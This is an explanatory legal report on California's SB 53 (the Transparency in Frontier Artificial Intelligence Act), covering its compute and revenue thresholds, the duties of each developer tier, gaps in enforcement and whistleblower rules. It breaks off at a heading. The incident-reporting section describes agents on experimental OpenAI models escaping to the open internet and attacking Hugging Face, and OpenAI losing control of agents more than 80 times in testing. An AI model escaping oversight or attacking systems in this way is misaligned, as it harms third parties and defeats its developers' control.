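# Who California's SB 53 covers: training a frontier model, affiliates and the $500 million revenue tier

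## What SB 53 is and how it came to have a revenue threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its Senate bill number, covers the AI models trained with the most computing power and the companies that build them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish basic facts about each covered model and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe. The law doesn't require a licence to train or release a model, and each company chooses its own safety measures.

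*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text available in AGORA, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

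Whether a company owes any of these duties depends on model-level tests, which are based on a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it, and developer-level tests, which are based on a property of the company or person developing the model, such as revenue. SB 53 uses both kinds, but legislators added the revenue test late and changed its threshold within weeks.

### Operations, models and developers

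A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the weights, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is easily confused with computing speed, which is the number of operations per second. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, makes this mistake at one point when it describes the bill's threshold as a number of operations per second.

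That threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the unsuccessful predecessor of SB 53, defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, because real clusters run below their theoretical speed.

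SB 53 covers a model only if it passes the compute threshold and is also a foundation model, which means that its training data are broad, its designers meant its output to be general, and people can adapt it to many distinct tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude easily meet this definition, but a model trained only on viewers' habits to suggest films on Netflix does not.

Three further definitions build on this one:

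- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training used "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". (Integer operations work on whole numbers, floating-point operations on numbers with a fractional part.) The count includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.
- A **frontier developer** is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.
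- A **large frontier developer** is one whose "annual gross revenues", added to those of its affiliates, came to more than $500 million in the calendar year before. Affiliates are, roughly, companies under the same control.

```
Foundation model
└── Frontier model: more than 10^26 operations
    └── Frontier developer: trained one, or started to
        ├── Smaller frontier developer: revenue of $500 million or less
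        └── Large frontier developer: revenue above $500 million
```

This report uses "smaller frontier developer" for a frontier developer that does not pass the revenue test, because the statute has no separate name for one. Such a developer must provide a short factual report when it releases a model and must report serious incidents, but only large frontier developers must publish a safety plan (the "frontier AI framework").

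### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

Wiener's first attempt at a law on frontier models was SB 1047, which passed both houses of the Legislature at the end of August 2024. It was stricter than SB 53. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

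SB 1047's coverage depended on the model. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer was to estimate that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning an already covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The dollar amounts were to rise each year with inflation.

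The price of computing power determines which of the two conditions is harder to meet. A run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million when computing power sells at one dollar per 10^18 operations. At any higher price, every run above 10^26 operations also exceeds the cost floor, so only the operation count matters. At a lower price, a run can pass 10^26 operations and still fall below the cost floor. At fifty cents, for example, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before SB 1047 applied. Cheaper computing would therefore have narrowed the bill's coverage, unless developers trained bigger models to match.

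The drafters meant the cost floor to spare small companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a June 2024 hearing, cites the floor in response to the bill's critics. Committee staff wrote that the requirements would apply only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and that only the Legislature could change that figure, although regulators could revise the operation count from 2027. They added that the bill set up no licensing regime and imposed no exorbitant costs on startups.

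SB 1047 had no test of company size. Its "developer" was whoever trained the model. A startup that spent $150 million of its investors' money on a single training run would have had the same duties as Google, while a giant corporation whose largest run cost $90 million would have had none.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He then convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer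 Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

### July 2025: compute alone, then $100 million in revenue

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to a later floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). That vote does not measure support for the transparency rules, which were not yet in the bill. Senator Scott Wiener added them on 8 July, after the working group had reported, and announced them the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

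The text of 8 July put duties on a "large developer", defined by compute alone as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener still promised in a press release that the bill would reach only "a small number of well-resourced companies". The drafters evidently thought that the compute threshold was enough to ensure this. A finding in the text stated that the threshold covered only highly resourced developers, who were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The bill's sponsors also wrote to the Assembly that SB 53 would place no burden on smaller companies.

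At its hearing on 16 July, the privacy committee took up a package of amendments that Wiener had agreed to. One of them added a second condition for being a large developer, annual gross revenues above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The condition counted only the developer's own revenue and did not mention affiliates. The relettering of the surrounding findings suggests that the finding about highly resourced developers was removed at the same time, and it is absent from the enacted law.

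The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two somewhat different reasons for the change. The first came from the working group, which had found training compute an imperfect guide to which models need oversight and suggested using it, if at all, as an easy first screen. The committee presented the revenue test as its response "to these concerns", though the working group's report had also cautioned against tests based on developer size. The second reason was to spare startups by applying the rules only to major developers, but committee staff named no startup that the compute threshold alone would have covered.

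The analysis calls $100 million "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic", the company that makes the Claude models, and cites Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, a proposal of 7 July 2025. Nine days after that proposal, the figure was in a bill that would regulate Anthropic. The July amendment applied it to a developer's total revenue in the previous year, so it is easy to confuse with SB 1047's $100 million threshold, which applied to the cost of training one model.

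Some of the July lobbying shows how unsettled the bill's scope still was. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, attacked its "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", although the 8 July text had no cost threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups took the position "oppose unless amended" and asked the Legislature to regulate based on the risk of the model rather than the size of the developer. They objected before the bill had a revenue test, and the amendment that followed moved the bill further from what they had asked for.

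### September 2025: $500 million and a second tier

The revenue threshold rose to $500 million between the privacy committee's July hearing and 2 September 2025. The increase is often grouped with the amendments of 5 September, which changed nearly everything around the figure but not the figure itself. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the bill as it stood on 2 September, already includes the $500 million threshold. The mistake is easy to make from later official papers. The Assembly floor analysis of the 5 September text, also titled California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the higher figure under "recent amendments". When the privacy committee heard the bill again on 11 September, its staff compared the new text with the version the committee had approved in July and listed all the differences together.

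| Text | Test of the model | Test of the developer | Who could change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | None | A state agency could change the operation count, but not the cost floor |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, July committee amendments | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in revenue | Attorney General, from 2027 |
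| SB 53, 2 September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 and as enacted | Over 10^26 operations | None for the basic duties; over $500 million, with affiliates, for the full set | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

Under the July text, a company below the revenue threshold had no disclosure duties, however large its model. The 2 September text kept that structure but raised the threshold to $500 million, which released every frontier developer with revenues between $100 million and $500 million. Three days later, the lower tier brought those companies back under lighter duties and also covered developers with revenues below $100 million, which the July amendments had left out. Committee staff described the September bill as narrower than the July one. That is true for developers with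 revenues above $100 million, whose duties shrank, but the September bill added duties for those with less revenue.

Staff explained the tiers in a second committee paper, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September. They wrote that better-resourced developers should carry the more stringent obligations, while all frontier developers kept a baseline of transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also wrote that the bill's author had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", through changes that included the higher revenue figure. Other concessions included dropping independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

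One of these changes clearly matches an earlier complaint. The July text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but extending the definition to less well-resourced developers would have required a new law. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had objected that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law. The 5 September text removed this power and instead required the California Department of Technology (CDT) to advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions.

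The $500 million revenue figure is harder to trace. None of the opposition letters reproduced in the committee and floor analyses asks for a higher threshold, and none of the analyses explains why the new figure was $500 million. The floor analysis of the 2 September text repeats the July reasoning about smaller startups almost word for word, with the larger number substituted. Applying the full set of duties to fewer companies presumably reduced resistance, but this is an inference, and the trade groups' stated objection had not changed. Their September letter still demanded that SB 53 "focus on model risk, not developer size". It also described the bill as covering 10^26-operation models only when their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooked the new lower tier.

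The concessions did not visibly shrink the list of opponents. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill in July and were still registered against it in September, when the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation joined them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association kept their position of "oppose unless amended". However, committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions, because the amendments had been published only late the week before.

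The bill's supporters included its sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action), many AI safety organisations, consumer and children's groups and unions, and the University of California. Anthropic was the most notable addition to the September list of supporters. Its letter praised the bill for concentrating on large companies and exempting smaller ones, which it considered "less likely to develop powerful models". Anthropic had supplied the original revenue figure, and it then backed the bill with a figure five times as high. Press coverage of the late changes was less favourable. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

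The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill again on 11 September. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill was back because the Assembly had amended it substantially on the floor after the July hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day. The Senate, where no one had voted against the bill in May, agreed to the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

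In the enacted findings, the Legislature says its purpose is to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for new legislation. The $500 million threshold is harder to change than the $100 million test in the July version of the bill, which the Attorney General could have replaced by regulation from 2027. SB 1047's dollar amounts would have risen with inflation, but SB 53's figure stays the same unless the Legislature passes a new act to change it.

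## What each tier of developer must do

A company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, just short of the compute threshold. If a company is a frontier developer, its revenue determines how many duties it has and whether the state can collect SB 53's civil penalties from it, even for breaking duties that apply to every frontier developer.

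The table is based on the enacted text in AGORA. Sections beginning with 22757 are in California's Business and Professions Code, and section 1107.1 is in its Labor Code. OES is the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

| Duty | Section | Who owes it | Who faces a penalty under 22757.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a model | 22757.12(c)(1) | All frontier developers | Large only |
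| Report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days | 22757.13(c)(1) | All | Large only |
| Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 22757.13(c)(2) | All | Large only |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | 22757.12(e)(1)(A) | All | Large only |
| Let safety staff report dangers, don't retaliate, and give them notice of their rights | Labor Code 1107.1(a), (b), (d) | All | No one |
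| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | 22757.12(a) | Large only | Large only |
| Review the framework yearly and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | 22757.12(b) | Large only | Large only, for failing to publish |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | 22757.12(c)(2) | Large only | Large only |
| Send OES summaries of risk assessments on internal use | 22757.12(d) | Large only | Large only |
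| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | 22757.12(e)(1)(B) | Large only | Large only |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Labor Code 1107.1(e) | Large only | No one |

### Duties that don't depend on revenue

The basic transparency report contains seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items requires the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities. The developer can include them in a system card, the longer document that AI companies usually publish with a new model.

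The duty to publish begins when the developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A smaller frontier developer therefore doesn't have to publish anything if its own engineers are the model's only users.

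Incident reporting applies before release as well as after it, but only to four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

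The first three kinds require actual harm. The drafters narrowed the definition in this way in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's committee analysis from that month. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Department of Justice later filed against OpenAI. Yet the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

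OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state says in its complaint that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires developers, whatever their revenue, to report such an episode only if it fits one of the four definitions.

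The ban on false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its frontier models and about how it manages that risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A smaller developer does not have to say anything about these risks, but the ban applies to anything it does say.

### What revenue above $500 million adds

A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the precautions it would then take, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and its response to incidents. The developer chooses its own standards, but the law requires it to follow whatever it writes in the framework.

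A dispute over OpenAI's framework concerns this duty. In the framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four categories of risk and assign a tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company said it was confident that it complied, and it had published tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied that the older policy doesn't assess loss of control, one of the four promised categories.

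A large developer's transparency report for a model must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and whatever else the developer did to meet the framework's requirements for that model. If OpenAI had assigned the tiers privately, that might therefore not help it.

A smaller developer could publish the same framework and later abandon it without breaking section 22757.12(a). It would break the law only if it misled people about how it was managing catastrophic risk, for instance by continuing to advertise tests it had stopped running.

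The tiers also differ on models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send OES a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives OES in writing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Legislative committee staff considered them particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. SB 53 requires nothing similar from smaller developers, even though their unreleased models may be just as capable.

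### The missing penalty for smaller developers

Section 22757.15 applies only to "a large frontier developer". It penalises one that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The codified wording in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) is the same.

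A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to do so. Summaries of the law can obscure this. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the $1 million penalty as applying to violations of "a frontier developer's obligations", without the word "large". *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, correctly limits the penalty to large frontier developers.

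OES may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead. SB 53 treats breaking that rule as "a violation of this chapter", but a smaller developer faces no penalty for this violation either.

The gap may be deliberate, since a $1 million penalty could badly hurt a startup and the Legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies. But committee staff had presented these duties as a baseline for every frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with giving the state no way under SB 53 to enforce them against smaller developers.

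### Whether the Unfair Competition Law could fill the gap

California's Unfair Competition Law is the most likely substitute. It bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its ban on unlawful practices "borrows violations of other laws", according to *Klein v. Chevron*, a 2012 appeals court decision quoted in the law firm guide *Unfair Competition Unlawful Fraudulent Business Practice*. A government lawyer could argue that releasing a frontier model without the report SB 53 requires is an unlawful business practice.

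The penalty would be small. The statutory text in LegalFina's *Section § 17200* sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, although a court might count more than one violation. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some other local government lawyers can sue for it. A court can also issue an injunction, and an order to publish the missing report would probably matter more than the penalty.

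The California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) supports this approach. The case concerned the Truth in Savings Act, a federal law on what banks must tell their depositors. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under the Act, and the bank argued that this ruled out any private enforcement. The court disagreed. Congress had kept the Act's savings clause, which preserved state disclosure laws consistent with the Act, and the court held that the Unfair Competition Law was one of those laws.

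SB 53 has a comparable clause, which says that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The Attorney General's exclusive right to sue covers only "a civil penalty described in this section", so it doesn't obviously block a penalty under a different statute.

SB 53 requires a transparency report from smaller developers but provides no penalty for skipping it. A smaller developer could argue that the Legislature decided whom to penalise and left it out, so it can't be sued under the Unfair Competition Law either. California courts don't let plaintiffs use that law against conduct that a more specific statute permits, which they call a "safe harbor". But the cases quoted in the law firm's guide also hold that a safe harbor "must be more than the absence of danger", and the lack of a penalty looks more like an absence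 of danger than permission to skip the report.

The argument for enforcement therefore seems stronger, at least in a suit by the state, but no court is known to have ruled on whether the Unfair Competition Law applies to a smaller developer that breaks SB 53. Private plaintiffs would have more difficulty than the state because they must show that they lost money or property. False statements about catastrophic risk would be easier to pursue than missing reports, since the Unfair Competition Law itself bans fraudulent practices and a plaintiff might not need to rely on SB 53.

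A pending case may clarify part of this. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 and said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The caption of the California Department of Justice's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53's penalty section. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law could still rely on breaches of SB 53. Even if the court addresses whether it can, the case can't directly decide what happens to a smaller developer, because OpenAI is a large frontier developer.

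### Whistleblowers and models below the threshold

The whistleblower rules are easier to enforce against a smaller developer, because employees can sue under them. They protect "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not silence or punish these employees for disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency and reporting rules.

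An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Courts can temporarily halt the retaliation and award legal fees to an employee who wins. If a smaller developer failed to publish a transparency report and then fired a safety engineer for telling the Attorney General, the engineer could sue over the firing, but SB 53 would provide no penalty for the missing report.

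These rules also cover more models than the rest of SB 53. The publishing and reporting duties concern frontier models, but the Labor Code chapter defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in terms of foundation models, with no minimum amount of training compute. The employer must still be a frontier developer, but the rules also protect its safety staff when they report dangers from its smaller foundation models.

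Suppose a company has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and still offers an older, general-purpose model that took 10^24. A safety engineer finds that the older model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. The company would not have to report even a serious incident involving that model to OES, because SB 53 only encourages reports about foundation models below the threshold. But SB 53 would protect the engineer for warning the Attorney General. If the older model were the company's only one, SB 53 would not protect the engineer. An existing law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees of any company who report legal violations, but a dangerous model may not violate any law.

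A narrow model, such as one trained only on protein data to predict protein shapes, probably falls outside even the Labor Code chapter because it is unlikely to count as a foundation model.

The Labor Code definition of a critical safety incident also includes tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads only to property damage, whereas the definition for reports to OES requires death or bodily injury. The broader definition slightly expands the group of covered employees to include anyone responsible for dealing with the risk of such a theft.

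The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from the covered group, and an employee with no responsibility for safety incidents has to rely on section 1102.5. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Only large developers must run a channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. They must also update the reporting employee monthly on any investigation and inform officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any accused of wrongdoing.

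### One model, two companies

Suppose two companies train identical foundation models, each using 2 × 10^26 operations. Their engineers start using the models in January 2027, and both companies release them in March. One company had revenue of $40 million in 2026 and the other had $4 billion, and neither has affiliates. Both are frontier developers, but only the one with $4 billion in revenue is a large frontier developer.

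| Event | Company with $40 million | Company with $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers start using the model internally | Owes no document to the public or OES | Must have a published framework, follow it, and send OES summaries of its internal-use risk assessments |
| Public release | Publishes the seven basic items | Publishes the seven items and summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
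| A critical safety incident occurs | Reports within 15 days, and within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same |
| It doesn't report the incident | Breaks SB 53 but faces no penalty under it; a suit under the Unfair Competition Law is possible but untested | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| It knowingly makes a false statement about the model's catastrophic risks | Breaks SB 53 but faces no penalty under it; a suit for fraudulent business practices is possible | Penalty of up to $1 million |
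| It drops a safety test that it had promised to run | No breach, unless it misleads people about how it manages catastrophic risk | Penalty of up to $1 million if the promise was in its framework |
| A safety engineer wants to raise a concern anonymously inside the company | Needs no anonymous channel | Must provide one |
| It fires a safety engineer for a protected report to the Attorney General | The engineer can sue | Same |

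The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.025 per cent of the larger company's yearly revenue. It would be 2.5 per cent of the smaller company's, but the penalty doesn't apply there. The larger company might worry more about having to publish a summary of how its model performed in tests for catastrophic risk, which customers and critics could read. The smaller company could run the same tests on an identical model, get alarming results and release the model without mentioning them.

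## Who counts as having trained or started training a model

The two companies in the last example trained their own models from start to finish, so both were clearly frontier developers. Many training runs are less straightforward, because a company can rent the computers, hire another firm to do the work, share the run with a partner, start from a model someone else released, or stop halfway.

Section 22757.11(h) of the Business and Professions Code defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. No known court decision interprets either condition. The best evidence of their meaning is the enacted text in AGORA, followed by the wording of SB 1047 and the views of legislative staff and law firms.

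### The wording of the definition

SB 53 doesn't define "person", but the word must include companies, because the law's definition of an affiliate describes one person controlling another. The law doesn't exempt universities or nonprofits. SB 1047 defined the word with a long list of legal forms ending with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 has no such list, so it is less clear whether a government laboratory is a person, or whether several companies working together can count as one.

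SB 53 sets no start or end date for "has trained." A company that finished a qualifying model in 2025, before the law took effect, and never trained another would still be a frontier developer in 2030. Acheson and Epstein (2025) likewise advise in *California SB 53*, a guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, that a company that becomes a frontier developer for a model keeps its duties for that model. A company that leaves an old model unchanged has little new paperwork for it, but must keep reporting critical safety incidents and, if its revenue is high enough, maintaining a framework. SB 53 has no procedure for giving up frontier developer status, even for a company that deletes the model.

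"Initiated the training of" extends the definition to a run that has started but not finished. Buying chips, collecting data and writing a plan don't count, because they come before training. Small trial runs used to choose the settings for a large one don't count either, because each trains a separate, smaller model. A company that is only preparing for its first frontier model has no duties under SB 53. SB 1047's duties would have started earlier, "before initiating training", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

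In a September 2025 analysis, California Legislature committee staff described a frontier developer more loosely, as someone who "has trained, or plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough computing power. Under that wording, a company with a plan and a large enough cluster would qualify months before it began training, while one that had begun training before securing all the chips it needed might not qualify. Neither result follows from the enacted words, which staff reproduced correctly elsewhere in the analysis. A court might consult the paraphrase if it found the statute ambiguous, but the statute uses "initiated", which doesn't ordinarily mean "planned".

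The law firm Goodwin's summary of SB 53 quotes the definition's words about training but omits the condition about computing power. A firm that had slightly modified someone else's frontier model could wrongly conclude from this summary that it was a frontier developer. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) describes the law too narrowly, as affecting developers that make a frontier model publicly available to Californians. The definition mentions neither release nor California. A company can be a frontier developer even if its own engineers are the model's only users, although California might struggle to enforce the law against a company with no connection to the state.

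### Becoming a frontier developer before a frontier model exists

Subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so no such model exists on the first day of a training run. Read literally, the definition means that nobody has initiated the training of a frontier model until the run passes the threshold, and perhaps not until it ends.

This literal reading leaves the words "or intends to use" with almost no purpose. Once a training run passes 10^26 operations, the company "has used" the required computing power and its intentions no longer matter. The intent clause would affect only someone who set out to add more than 10^26 operations to a model already above the threshold, and the drafters are unlikely to have written it for so rare a case. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

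The better reading is that "frontier model" in subdivision (h) includes the model that a run is meant to produce. A company then becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Other parts of SB 53 support this:

- The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from the "development" of a frontier model, which makes most sense if the term can describe a model still in development.
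- When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider how far people can tell, before they begin training, whether the law will apply to them. This concerns future definitions, so it is weaker evidence, but it shows that the Legislature wanted early answers.
- Section 5 tells courts to interpret the act liberally so as to achieve its purposes.

Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* also describes the law as applying to developers that have trained a frontier model or "are in the process of training" one. A company facing a penalty could still argue for the literal reading by pointing out that the Legislature put the intent clause in the definition of the developer but not in the definition of the model.

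### A run that takes 58 days

A hypothetical company owns 50,000 chips and has never trained a frontier model. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, which is below the manufacturer's specified maximum.

```
50,000 × 4 × 10^14     = 2 × 10^19 operations per second
10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19)    = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days
```

The cluster adds about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. The table applies the better reading to two possible plans for the same cluster.

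| End of day | Operations so far | Plan: 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Plan: 8 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| 30 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Frontier developer, unless it has abandoned the run | Not a frontier developer |
| 47 | 8.1 × 10^25 | Frontier developer | Not one, unless it has decided to continue past 10^26 |
| 58 | 1.002 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer, if the run is still going |

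On day 1, the two companies have done the same amount of training and differ only in their plans. On the literal reading, neither would be a frontier developer until day 58.

Suppose the company with the larger plan abandons the run on day 30 because the results are poor. It initiated the run, but it has used only about half the required computing power and no longer intends to use the rest. Because the statute uses the present tense "intends", the company most likely stops being a frontier developer when it drops the plan. A pause to repair the cluster would be different, since the company would still intend to finish.

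On the rival reading, a company's intention when it starts the run determines its status permanently. The law would then still cover a company that has no frontier model and no plans for one. But this reading would also keep the ban on retaliation in force after a company abandons a run. Suppose a safety engineer warned the Attorney General on day 20 and the company abandoned the run on day 30. On the better reading, the company would then stop being a frontier developer, and it could fire the engineer on day 40 because the ban would no longer apply to it. A court might avoid this by holding that the ban protects anyone who made a report while the company had the status, but the text doesn't address the problem.

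If the company starts again from scratch, the operations from the failed run probably don't count towards the new model. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, and a failed run that contributes nothing to the new model's weights is neither. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for also counting discarded branches of a project, because developers could otherwise shift much of their work into exempt activities.

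If managers at the company with the smaller plan see good results on day 47 and decide to continue to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the company becomes a frontier developer at that moment, eleven days before the run crosses the threshold. If nobody decides to continue and the run crosses the threshold because of a counting error, the company becomes one on day 58. The words "has used" apply even if the company doesn't know how much computing power it has used.

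A company can't delay becoming a frontier developer by splitting training into stages. Later fine-tuning adds to a model's total, so a company that plans 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is planning 1.1 × 10^26 in all. It would be a frontier developer as soon as initial training began. If it had planned only the first stage and decided on the second a year later, it would become one when it began the second.

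Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. They might estimate a finished model's training compute from its size and data, but the intended length of a run appears only in the company's budgets, chip reservations and internal messages. The California Department of Technology, which is reviewing the definitions, must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

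### Duties during training

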